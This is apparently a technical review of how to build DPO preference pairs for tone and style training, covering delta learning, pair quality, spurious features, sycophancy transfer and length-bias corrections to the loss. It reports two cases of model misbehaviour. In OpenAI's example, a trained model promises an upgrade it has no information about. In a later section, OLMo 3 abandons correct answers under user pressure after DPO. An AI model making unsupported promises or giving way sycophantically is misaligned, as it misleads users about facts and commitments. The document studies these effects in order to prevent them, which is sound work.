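Delta learning takes a stronger model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected, so no judge is needed. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired responses from two models of the same family, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, gave an average of 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the new pairs.

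A larger model tends to write more than a smaller one, but it is not reliably warmer or more formal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model, found that in a fifth of its delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Its developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. Without such a filter, these pairs would work against training for concision.

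### OpenAI's worked example

OpenAI's 2025 guide applies the method of opposite system prompts to a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp. It starts with ten customer questions about topics such as returns, warranties and gift wrapping. GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, wrote 49 related questions for each, giving 500 prompts including the originals.

The same model then answered every prompt twice. One system prompt described an "exceptionally energetic, outrageously friendly and enthusiastic" agent, and the other a terse, factual agent with no empathy or politeness. Each reply was limited to 80 tokens. In the finished pairs, OpenAI replaced both system prompts with a neutral one, "You are a customer-support assistant," so that the model would learn to use the style without being told to. A developer should store each pair with the system prompt that the finished product will use.

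OpenAI held back 50 pairs for validation and 50 for testing, and trained GPT-4.1 mini on the other 400. Training used a beta of 0.1 and made two passes over the data in batches of eight, or 100 steps. GPT-4.1 then scored the responses on a scale where 2 out of 4 meant polite but without obvious enthusiasm, and 3 required at least one visible sign of it. The mean score rose from 2.525 before training to 2.975 after.

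The guide prints only one reply from the trained model, which opens with "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that." The reply has no emojis and is much calmer than the chosen responses, which is consistent with a short training run that stopped well before the optimum.

OpenAI's code splits the prompts into training and test sets in order, without shuffling them, so 49 of the 50 test prompts are variants of a single question about faster shipping. The training set includes the original question but none of its variants. The result therefore suggests only that the tone carried over to one nearly new topic.

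The printed example also shows a change in content. When asked about faster delivery, the original model said it depends on the store's policies. The trained model wrote that there was "a good chance" of an upgrade and promised to check the order's status, though it had no information about either. The judge's scale has no penalty for unsupported promises. OpenAI presents the dataset as an illustration and advises developers to collect a high-quality one for real use.

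### What makes a pair useful

Researchers disagree about how good the chosen response must be and how much worse the rejected one should be. Pan and colleagues think the quality of the chosen response matters most. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge to compare a model's responses with a reference model's and corrects the score for length. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

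When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected one changed. In another test, Pan and colleagues found that widening the quality gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

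Geng and colleagues found that preference pairs can improve a model even when both responses come from weaker models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. In a comparison of 21 datasets, performance improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Better chosen responses helped until they matched the level of the model being trained, but further improvements made little difference.

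Both studies found that very weak chosen responses limit the gain, and that making the rejected response worse stops helping once it is clearly worse than the chosen one. They differ on whether chosen responses far above the model's own level are worth using. Pan and colleagues measured mainly chat quality, where such responses helped, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks that include mathematics and factual knowledge.

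Studies also disagree about how much the two responses in a pair should differ. The developers of Olmo 3 first tried to improve an older dataset by using a better judge and newer models, and gained nothing. They suspected that all the responses had become too good to differ much. Adding responses from weak models and always rejecting the worst response raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. He et al., however, found that gaps of 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 9 worked best. These pairs led to scores 5.4 points higher than pairs with gaps of 4 or more, and 1.3 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 also did much better than pairs with the same gaps but lower-scoring chosen responses.

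Won and colleagues describe this as a conflict between strong contrast and fine distinctions. For style, the kind of contrast matters. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that compares the difference in reward between two responses with how much they differ in wording and in probability under the reference model. By that standard, the responses in a good style pair differ a lot in the wanted property and little in everything else. A formal reply and a casual rewrite with the same facts can meet this standard.

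Most of these results concern general quality, where a higher score is always better. A style usually has a preferred level, so the reply that scores highest for friendliness may be too friendly. The advice to choose the highest-scoring response therefore applies to style only if the score measures closeness to the wanted style. The need for a clear contrast between chosen and rejected responses is more likely to apply, because a property that is equally common in both cancels out in the density-ratio formula.

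Geng and colleagues also ran one direct test of a style feature, the number of bold headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with two or three headings and counted the headings in its replies to new prompts:

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
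| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past any example, until almost every word was a heading. A difference of one heading was enough to cause this, so a style pair does not need an extreme chosen response. The test covers one countable feature in a small model, and tone may change less dramatically. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that moderate examples will produce a moderate result.

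### On-policy and off-policy responses

He et al. tested how the source of a response affects training. The best method paired a response from the model being trained with one from another model and chose the better of the two, regardless of source. It scored 1.4 points higher than using only outside responses and 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own.

The results were much worse when a response's source showed whether it was chosen or rejected. Across three benchmarks, the mixed pairs led to an average of 29.4. The average was 23.4 when all the chosen responses came from the model and all the rejected ones from outside. Swapping the sources lowered it to 15.9, slightly below the untrained model's 16.9. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial signs of the source, and that training suppressed its normal way of writing.

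Pairing a prompted teacher with an untouched student creates this same arrangement, but it does not always fail. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Pan and colleagues used fixed, high-quality chosen responses and sampled the rejected ones from the policy as it trained. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.7 to 37.6, close to the 35.8 from SFT on the chosen responses alone. They also show mathematically that DPO approximates SFT in this setting when beta is small. Refreshing the rejected responses may have prevented the collapse, because training did not keep pushing the policy away from the same texts.

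A developer with a fixed dataset can avoid the problem by using each source for both chosen and rejected replies. For example, the teacher can also write some replies in the wrong style, and the student, given a system prompt, can write some in the right style. Even a small share of on-policy data may help. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% gave almost the same result. With poor chosen responses, the gain was only about 2 points.

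### Prompts and conversations

The prompts should resemble those the finished model will receive, including its system prompt, and cover the same range of topics and moods. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. Real models share weights across responses and do generalise, as in OpenAI's shipping questions, but developers have to test how far this generalisation extends.

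Several pairs for one prompt are no substitute for more prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. Training on 325 pairs built from 65 prompts did not improve on SFT, while training on 97 or 65 pairs improved on it slightly. The differences were under 0.3 points on a measure of text overlap, so they are only weak evidence. The mix of topics can also have unexpected effects. When the developers of Olmo 3 added more programming prompts, the model's programming scores fell. They tested nine mixtures and kept the one that worked best.

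In a pair taken from a longer conversation, the earlier turns should be identical. The Olmo 3 team let the two versions differ only in the last turn, because otherwise it would be unclear which turn made one better. They produced 10,000 such prompts, half by having a model write follow-up requests and half by placing related questions before the original one.

He and colleagues found little benefit from multi-turn prompts, apart from a small gain on the second turn of one chat benchmark, but their benchmarks did not measure tone over a conversation. An apology may comfort a customer the first time but annoy them the fifth, and a model can learn this only from pairs that include earlier turns. In Wang and colleagues' data, rewrites for early in a conversation more often added acknowledgement, while later ones more often made the suggested action more concrete.

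### How many pairs

OpenAI recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, although it used 400 in its demonstration. The set in which He and colleagues combined their best choices had 14,000. The Index SLM team used more than 100,000 for writing, instruction-following and safety together. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores for chat and logic puzzles rose as pairs were added, up to about 75,000 to 100,000, and then stalled or fell.

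Careful selection can reduce the number of preference pairs needed. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 16,500 pairs of solutions to math problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solutions, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. An LLM judge rated each solution on five qualities, such as whether each step followed from the last. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only the pairs with the largest differences in one quality.

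With 1,000 selected pairs, accuracy improved by up to 2.3 percentage points on hard mathematics problems. With 5,000, accuracy was within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set, and in some tests the smaller set did better. The most reliable selection criterion was how well the reasoning steps followed from one another. Lee and colleagues studied only reasoning, and selecting pairs with the largest differences in tone could fill a dataset with exaggerated examples. A developer who selects pairs this way would also need to train on a random subset of the same size to tell whether the selection helped or the full set was larger than necessary.

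Most of these figures come from training general ability, which involves many more skills than tone does. For one style property, about 1,000 pairs, each on a different prompt, is a reasonable start. If doubling that number makes no measurable difference on new prompts, it is better to work on exceptions and on topics where the style still fails.

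## Checking what else differs between chosen and rejected responses

DPO strengthens any regular difference between the two sides, including differences that nobody has named.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified class of models and found two ways they can learn an unwanted feature. In the first, the feature is more common among the chosen responses on average. In the second, the averages are equal, but the feature varies with the wanted property from pair to pair. For example, chosen responses that are much warmer than the rejected ones might also be longer, while those that are only slightly warmer might be shorter. The length differences then average out over the dataset but can still affect what the model learns. Collecting more pairs in the same way removes neither problem.

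### Four differences in one template

Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, used DPO to make models more supportive towards people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease. They had a language model answer each question twice, following a template with these instructions:

| Property | Rejected response | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Rude and cold | Friendly and sympathetic |
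| Vocabulary | Complex | Simple |
| Medication and supplements | Prescribes them | Does not prescribe them |
| Length | 200 tokens | 100 tokens |

They built the pairs from 1,000 questions and trained three models with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. They tested the models on 500 other questions. An LLM judge scored empathy, a formula estimated the US school grade needed to read each answer, and a classifier scored formality.

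| Model | Empathy (0–1) | Reading grade | Formality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 → 0.725 | 12.7 → 12.0 | 0.878 → 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.522 → 0.720 | 10.4 → 9.3 | 0.918 → 0.976 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.707 → 0.756 | 11.9 → 9.3 | 0.964 → 0.856 |

An LLM judge also scored factual correctness, which rose in all three models. The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper's text reports Llama's empathy score rising from 0.71 to 0.83, which does not match its table, and formality rising across models, although Mistral's score fell. DeepSeek's empathy and correctness scores are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

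Even with reliable figures, the experiment could not show which difference the models learned. If the generating model followed the template, the chosen response was warmer, simpler, less prescriptive and shorter in every pair, so all four properties predict the label equally well. The judge may have rewarded real warmth, or it may have rated short, plain answers as more considerate. The evaluation did not measure length, so the models may also have learned to leave out information a caregiver needed.

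Test pairs that differ in only one property can help separate the four. One set could contain warm and cold versions of the same advice at the same length, and another could contain equally warm answers of different lengths. If the trained model's reward margins are large on the second set, the model has learned to favour or avoid length itself. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the average squared margin on pairs that differ only in an unwanted feature.

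### Auditing one feature at a time

It is cheaper to find such differences before training. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single yes-or-no feature predicts the label. Imagine guessing the chosen response in each pair by looking only for emojis. If one response has an emoji, guess that one. If both or neither do, toss a coin. The accuracy of this rule is:

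accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |rate among chosen − rate among rejected|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. If emojis were more common among the rejected responses, the rule would make the opposite prediction.

Suppose that emojis appear in 90% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones, independently. In 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pairs, only the chosen response has an emoji, and the rule is right every time. In another 14%, both responses or neither have one, and the coin is right half the time, adding 7%. The total is 92.5%, which matches the formula: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925.

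Curci and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that two models write their responses independently. For a yes-or-no feature, the formula holds even without this assumption, because pairs in which both or neither response has the feature add equally to the two rates. So a developer can also use it on rewritten pairs.

A score of 0.5 means the feature alone carries no information about the label. With 1,000 pairs, chance rarely moves the score by more than about 0.02, so a score of 0.55 points to a real difference. That difference can have a large effect on the trained model. The bullet points in the earlier example score only 0.55, but training to the optimum could put them in almost every response.

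An overall score can hide differences within topics. Suppose emojis appear in 60% of chosen and 20% of rejected replies about deliveries, and these percentages are reversed for returns. If the two topics are equally common, the overall score is 0.5, but the score within each topic is 0.7. The model can learn to use more emojis when discussing deliveries and fewer when discussing returns, so the audit should cover each topic separately.

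For length, the equivalent score is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, counting ties as half. Other features to check in customer service replies include exclamation marks, lists, apologies, closing questions, refusals and promises. The intended style should score well above 0.5. A developer also has to decide which features belong to that style. For example, contractions are part of a casual style but may be accidental in a dataset meant to show empathy.

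A list can only include features that somebody thought of. Comparing how often each token appears in the chosen and rejected responses can reveal others. In a pilot experiment for *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal trained a Llama 2 chat model on pairs in which one model had written every chosen response and another every rejected one. After training, five of the ten tokens whose frequency had risen most were parts of emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks. Several of these tokens were much more common in the chosen training responses than in the rejected ones, so a count before training would have revealed them.

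A classifier can test several features together. Curci and colleagues gave a simple one 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, from answers to school mathematics problems. Without any information about whether the answers were correct, it ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generating models and 100% of the time for another.

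### One pair of generators against many

Curci and colleagues also tested whether these traces of the generating models affect the result. They started with a preference dataset of responses from many models, labeled by an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of two models from one family, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen, as delta learning does.

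The original data improved the average benchmark score of all six models. With responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of the six got worse, and the other three improved less than on the original data. Four of the models were also trained on data from four more generator pairs and from a pool of nine generators without a judge. The table shows the average changes in percentage points across seven benchmarks.

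| Trained model | Many generators and a judge | One generator pair (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

More generators helped three of the four models, but all four still did best with the original data. That dataset also had a judge, so the number of generators cannot explain the whole gap. The pool of nine generators was also less mixed than its size suggests, because Curci and colleagues sorted them into three tiers by ability, and only the three in the middle tier wrote both chosen and rejected responses.

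The training statistics gave the opposite impression. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, was about 27% higher with a single generator pair than with the original data. The models had become better at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses but had not improved as much at the tasks. High reward accuracy can therefore be a warning sign when the labels depend on the source of the responses.

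The evidence linking formatting to poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain. Their benchmarks measure abilities such as mathematics and programming, not tone. The finding that two sources are easy to tell apart is more relevant to style training.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Some differences do not show up in the text of the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues traced how OLMo 3 7B became more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure.

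Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model then switched to a wrong answer. It was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed at about that level after reinforcement learning. When the user named a specific wrong option, the rate was already 97.5% before DPO, so the increase applies only to vaguer objections.

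The preference data did not obviously teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations, and 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, none of them with sycophantic agreement. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. The one-feature audit would give agreement a score of 0.502 and would not flag it.

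The cause appears to be the models that wrote the responses. In the delta-learning half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The sycophantic agreement rate was 13.6% for Qwen3-32B and 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. Training on this half alone raised OLMo's rate to 38% in the paper's table, or 35% in its text, far above the rate of either Qwen model.

This overshoot fits the density-ratio formula, in which the relative difference between the two sides matters more than the level on either side. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers, each pair from one family, and compared the results with this quantity:

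ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen teacher / sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

It explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76). One combination shows why the ratio matters. OLMo 2 32B gave way in 27% of cases and OLMo 2 7B in 46%. When the 32B model's responses were used as chosen and the 7B model's as rejected, the trained model's rate stayed at 12%, far below both teachers' rates.

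Swapping the labels on the original Qwen responses reduced the rate to 0.6%, but it is not a remedy because the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 56% before DPO to 39%. The drop was partly because many of its answers were too wordy to fit the test's length limit. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate to only 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from contrasts, including IPO, raised it at least as much as DPO, so changing the loss does not solve the problem.

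Blank and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find the pairs most closely associated with the change. Removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy either, although in an earlier study, filtering out 30,000 pairs with the same method removed most of a different unwanted behaviour. The signal for sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

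The trait also took many pairs to build up. Training on 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised the rate from 12.5% to 14.3%, while training on 75,000 raised it to 31%. A style dataset of 1,000 pairs may therefore transfer little of such a trait. However, these runs made only one pass over the data, and style training often makes several, so a small dataset could still transfer more of it.

The study covers models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, measured with factual questions. It does not show whether warmth or formality spreads in the same hidden way.

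### Making the two sides more alike

Matching lengths is the easiest remedy. Unless concision is the goal, the longer response should be the chosen one in about half of the pairs. Limiting the length ratio is not enough, because chosen responses that are always 10% longer would pass the limit, and length would still predict the label every time. Length matching also does not control for differences in format or wording. Curci and colleagues found almost no typical length difference between the responses of OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 1B, but data from this model pair still gave smaller average gains than the original dataset in all four trained models.

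When one response in a pair is a rewrite of the other, most of the content stays the same, but the rewriter's habits, such as smoother grammar or a favourite phrase, appear only in the rewrite.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting a response to add a feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair, so both have passed through the same model. This does not remove changes that come with the instruction itself. A model asked to sound more sympathetic may also start to agree with the user, and the second rewrite will remove both the sympathy and the agreement.

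If several responses to each prompt already exist, a developer can choose the two that differ least in irrelevant ways. The measure from *DCRM* can rank the candidate pairs:

DCRM = (σ(reward difference) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The reward difference comes from a reward model. Edit distance is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward difference of 2, an edit distance of 40 and a log-probability difference of 20 scores 0.0062. A second pair with values of 3, 150 and 60 scores 0.0021, so the first pair is better despite its smaller reward difference.

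Across their training runs, Huang and Goyal found a correlation of 0.59 between a dataset's average DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. In one test with Llama 3.2 1B, selecting pairs by reward difference led to a win rate of 21.7%, and selecting them by DCRM led to 24.5%. When they ignored the reward and chose the most similar responses, a Llama 2 model reached only 14.8%, compared with 22.4% when they used DCRM.

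For style training, DCRM's reward difference should come from a score for the wanted style instead of the reward model, because Huang and Goyal list tone, empathy and formality among the irrelevant features, and here one of them is the target. Even then, DCRM cannot identify what else differs between the responses. For example, adding "you're right" to a reply changes very few tokens but may make it sycophantic.

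Using several generators reduces the influence of any one model's habits, especially if each model writes both chosen and rejected responses. For example, Tülu 3's original preference data came from many models, and its sycophantic agreement rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. But using several generators does not remove traits that better models tend to share. In OLMo 3, the half of the data that came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as judge, still raised the rate from 12% to 21%.

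### Adding pairs that work against a feature

A developer who finds an unwanted difference between chosen and rejected responses can add pairs in which it is reversed. In the emoji example, each added pair would have a friendly chosen response without emojis and a cold rejected response with them. If 90% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones in 1,000 pairs have emojis, balancing them would take 850 added pairs, so removing most of the emojis from the original responses would be easier.

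Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this idea on reward models, not on DPO. They took pairs in which neither response had a certain fault, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with human judgements fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points on tests of vague answers, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not over-rewarded these two features before this training, so the extra pairs made them penalise the features too much. A developer should therefore confirm that a feature is a problem before adding pairs against it.

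Ties are a gentler option. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature, and each version is marked as chosen half the time. For a reward margin m, the average loss over both orders is:

−1/2 × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest when m is 0, so ties train the model to be indifferent to the feature instead of averse to it.

Moya and colleagues tested ties with Llama 3.2 1B on pairs in which the chosen response was always the safer one and usually had more emojis. They made ties by removing the emojis from safe responses, then tested the model on pairs in which the unsafe response usually had more emojis. With 500 randomly selected ties, the model ranked 59.3% of the test pairs correctly. Using the 500 ties on which an earlier version of the model had the largest margins raised this to 68.4%, which still left nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong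 order.

Ties and opposing pairs only work if the developer knows about the feature and can change it without changing anything else. That is easy with emojis, but not with a general tendency to give way under pressure, which is not visible in any single response.

### Testing the teachers before training

The behaviour of the two teachers predicted the result better than the text of the pairs did, so a developer can test the teachers before using their responses by giving both the same questions about facts, disputed claims, refusals and promises. If one gives in to 12% of mistaken complaints and the other to 3%, the fourfold difference is a warning, even though both rates are fairly low. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy.

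When one model writes both responses under opposite system prompts, it is in effect two teachers. Each needs testing with its prompt in place, because it is hard to predict a prompt's effects from its wording. When Blank and colleagues told a model that it yields to social pressure, it abandoned correct answers 38.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Telling it that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points.

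This check misses behaviours that nobody thought to test, and similar teachers do not guarantee a good result. The teachers' rates left about a quarter of the variation in the 15 runs unexplained, so the developer should also ask the trained model the same questions.

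## Training for concision

DPO commonly makes responses longer, so a developer who wants shorter ones has to counteract this effect. Park, Ermon and colleagues were the first to study it, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human preferences about dialogue. The chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet after DPO the model's responses were about twice as long. Most of the growth came within the first tenth of the first pass over the data, and a lower beta led to longer responses.

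Park and colleagues also tested how closely the implicit reward followed length. They found little or no relationship on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on responses that the trained models wrote. A developer who only checks rewards on the training pairs can therefore miss this dependence on length.

### How general the effect is

Later studies mostly found the same tendency. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with DPO, which lengthened their responses on AlpacaEval 2 by 8 to 41%. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used judgements from 227 people. DPO lengthened the average response of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 289 to 385 tokens, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 310 to 378.

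The raters in that dataset favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, each in roughly 73% of the comparisons where the two responses differed on it. But DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown, so models seem to learn length more easily than other features with the same audit score.

DPO sometimes shortens responses. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), it cut one model's responses from 1,254 to 921 tokens and another's from 580 to 533. One of the six models that Liu, Bai and colleagues trained wrote longer responses on AlpacaEval 2 but shorter ones on another chat benchmark. A developer should measure response length on the prompts that matter, before and after training, instead of assuming it will rise or fall.

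### Why the number of tokens matters

DPO's implicit reward sums one term per token. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats in both an 80-token response and a 140-token one, so the totals rise by 4 and 7 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the reward margin grows by 0.3 if the longer response is the chosen one and shrinks by 0.3 if it is the rejected one. The loss changes even though the model hasn't learned which response is better.

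Every token before the end of a response also counts as a decision not to stop. When the chosen response is 60 tokens longer, a training step has 60 more pushes towards continuing than towards stopping, and it lowers the probability of ending where the rejected response ended. A very small change at each token can make responses much longer. A model that stops with a probability of 1 in 80 at each token writes 80 tokens on average. Halving that probability doubles the average length, but raises the log-probability of continuing by only 0.006 nats per token.

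This simple model fits the dialogue data fairly well, because it predicts a standard deviation close to the mean, and the actual standard deviation was about 74 tokens. It can be combined with the density-ratio formula from Pan and colleagues. If the reference model averages 80 tokens, the average length of the policy that minimises the loss is about:

1 / [1/80 − (1/75.7 − 1/79.6) / β]

This gives 89 tokens for a beta of 0.5 and 166 for a beta of 0.1. For a beta of 0.05, the average has no limit. The calculation matches the observed doubling partly by luck, since real runs stop before the optimum and real responses end when their content is complete. Still, it shows that a gap of four tokens can double the length.

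Liu, Bai and colleagues offer another explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and show that the less likely response has the larger derivative. Longer responses are usually less likely, so they conclude that DPO mainly raises the probability of long chosen responses. But training updates the model's parameters, and the DPO gradient with respect to those parameters weights the two log-probabilities equally, so this argument does not by itself explain the lengthening. They argue more convincingly that when the chosen response is the shorter one, DPO can lower the loss by making the long response less likely, without necessarily making the short one more likely.

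### Four corrections to the loss

**R-DPO.** Park and colleagues subtract a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and derive the loss as before. If m is the ordinary reward margin and |y| is the number of tokens in a response, the result is:

R-DPO loss = −log σ( m + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) )

The sign is correct because a longer chosen response increases the sum, which reduces the gradient weight, so the pair has less effect on the model. The table shows this for a margin of 0.5 and an α of 0.01.

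| Pair | Length term | Sum inside σ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lengths, no correction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| 80 tokens chosen over 140 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.525 |
| 140 tokens chosen over 80 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 0.250 |

The correction gives the pair that favours the shorter response about twice the weight of the other pair. They would otherwise have the same weight.

In the dialogue experiment, R-DPO kept responses only slightly longer than the SFT model's. After two passes over the data, the R-DPO model won more comparisons than the ordinary DPO model, with responses almost half as long. This result is more persuasive because GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favour long responses.

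α is hard to choose. At the optimum, the penalty multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α|y|/β), before rescaling. With an α of 0.01 and a β of 0.1, 60 extra tokens make a response about 400 times less likely. Training that stops early applies only part of this penalty, so the same α can be mild in one run and severe in another. Ferrara and colleagues found that an α of 0.005 brought responses almost back to their original length. An α of 0.02, a published setting, cut them to 138 tokens, less than half the original length.

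**Length-normalised DPO.** This version divides each log-ratio by the length of its response. *Olmo 3* gives the loss as:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − (β/|rejected|) log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Olmo 3 sets beta to 5, since an average per token is much smaller than a sum. With the average, if every token in both responses gains 0.05 nats, the margin stays at 0, whatever the lengths. But normalisation cannot correct biased labels. If the chosen responses are usually longer, the model can still learn the habits that make them long, such as adding a closing summary. Olmo 3 used this loss and still had to filter its data by length.

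**SimPO.** Simple Preference Optimization, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also averages over tokens but has no reference model:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ )

The margin by which the chosen response should win is γ. Without a reference model, it is essential to average the log-probability over the tokens. Suppose an 80-token response has a log-probability of −96 and a 140-token response has one of −182. The shorter response's total is 86 nats higher, mostly because it has fewer tokens, while the averages of −1.2 and −1.3 are close. The drawback for style training is that nothing in this loss keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, although the developer wants to change only the style.

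**LD-DPO.** Liu, Bai and colleagues keep the sum but discount the part of the longer response that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If the shorter response has k tokens, they replace the log-probability of each response with:

log-probability of the first k tokens + c × log-probability of the remaining tokens

A c of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a c of 0 ignores the extra text. When every token gains 0.05 nats, a c of 0.5 reduces the 140-token response's gain from 7 nats to 5.5, which halves the spurious margin from 0.3 to 0.15. The best values for three instruction-tuned models were between 0.3 and 0.6. A c of 0 did worse, which suggests that the extra text also contains things people really prefer.

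The next table shows their results for two versions of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2. The score is the win rate after correction for length.

| Training | Base version: tokens | Base version: score | Instruct version: tokens | Instruct version: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 | 8.4 | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6 | 393 | 40.2 |
| R-DPO | 155 | 12.2 | 318 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 194 | 10.0 | 374 | 39.1 |
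| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8 | 308 | 44.0 |

LD-DPO had the highest score for all six models tested. However, Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of c for their own method and list only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO, so the comparison favours LD-DPO. The ranking of the other methods also varies between studies. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, SimPO beat DPO by 8 points on one model while writing shorter responses, and R-DPO scored 10 points below DPO. Length corrections may also weaken when a developer runs several rounds of DPO with new responses in each. In that setting, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that R-DPO reduced length only a little.

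### Learning the size of the bias

Ferrara and colleagues learn the strength of the correction from the labels instead of fixing it in advance. Their method, BA-DPO, counts a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. It adds a number θ to the margin when the chosen response is long and subtracts θ when the rejected response is long. Training adjusts θ together with the model, and θ settled near 0.8 for the smaller model. At that value, a pair with a margin of 0.5 before the correction has a gradient weight of 0.21 if the long response was chosen and 0.57 if it was rejected.

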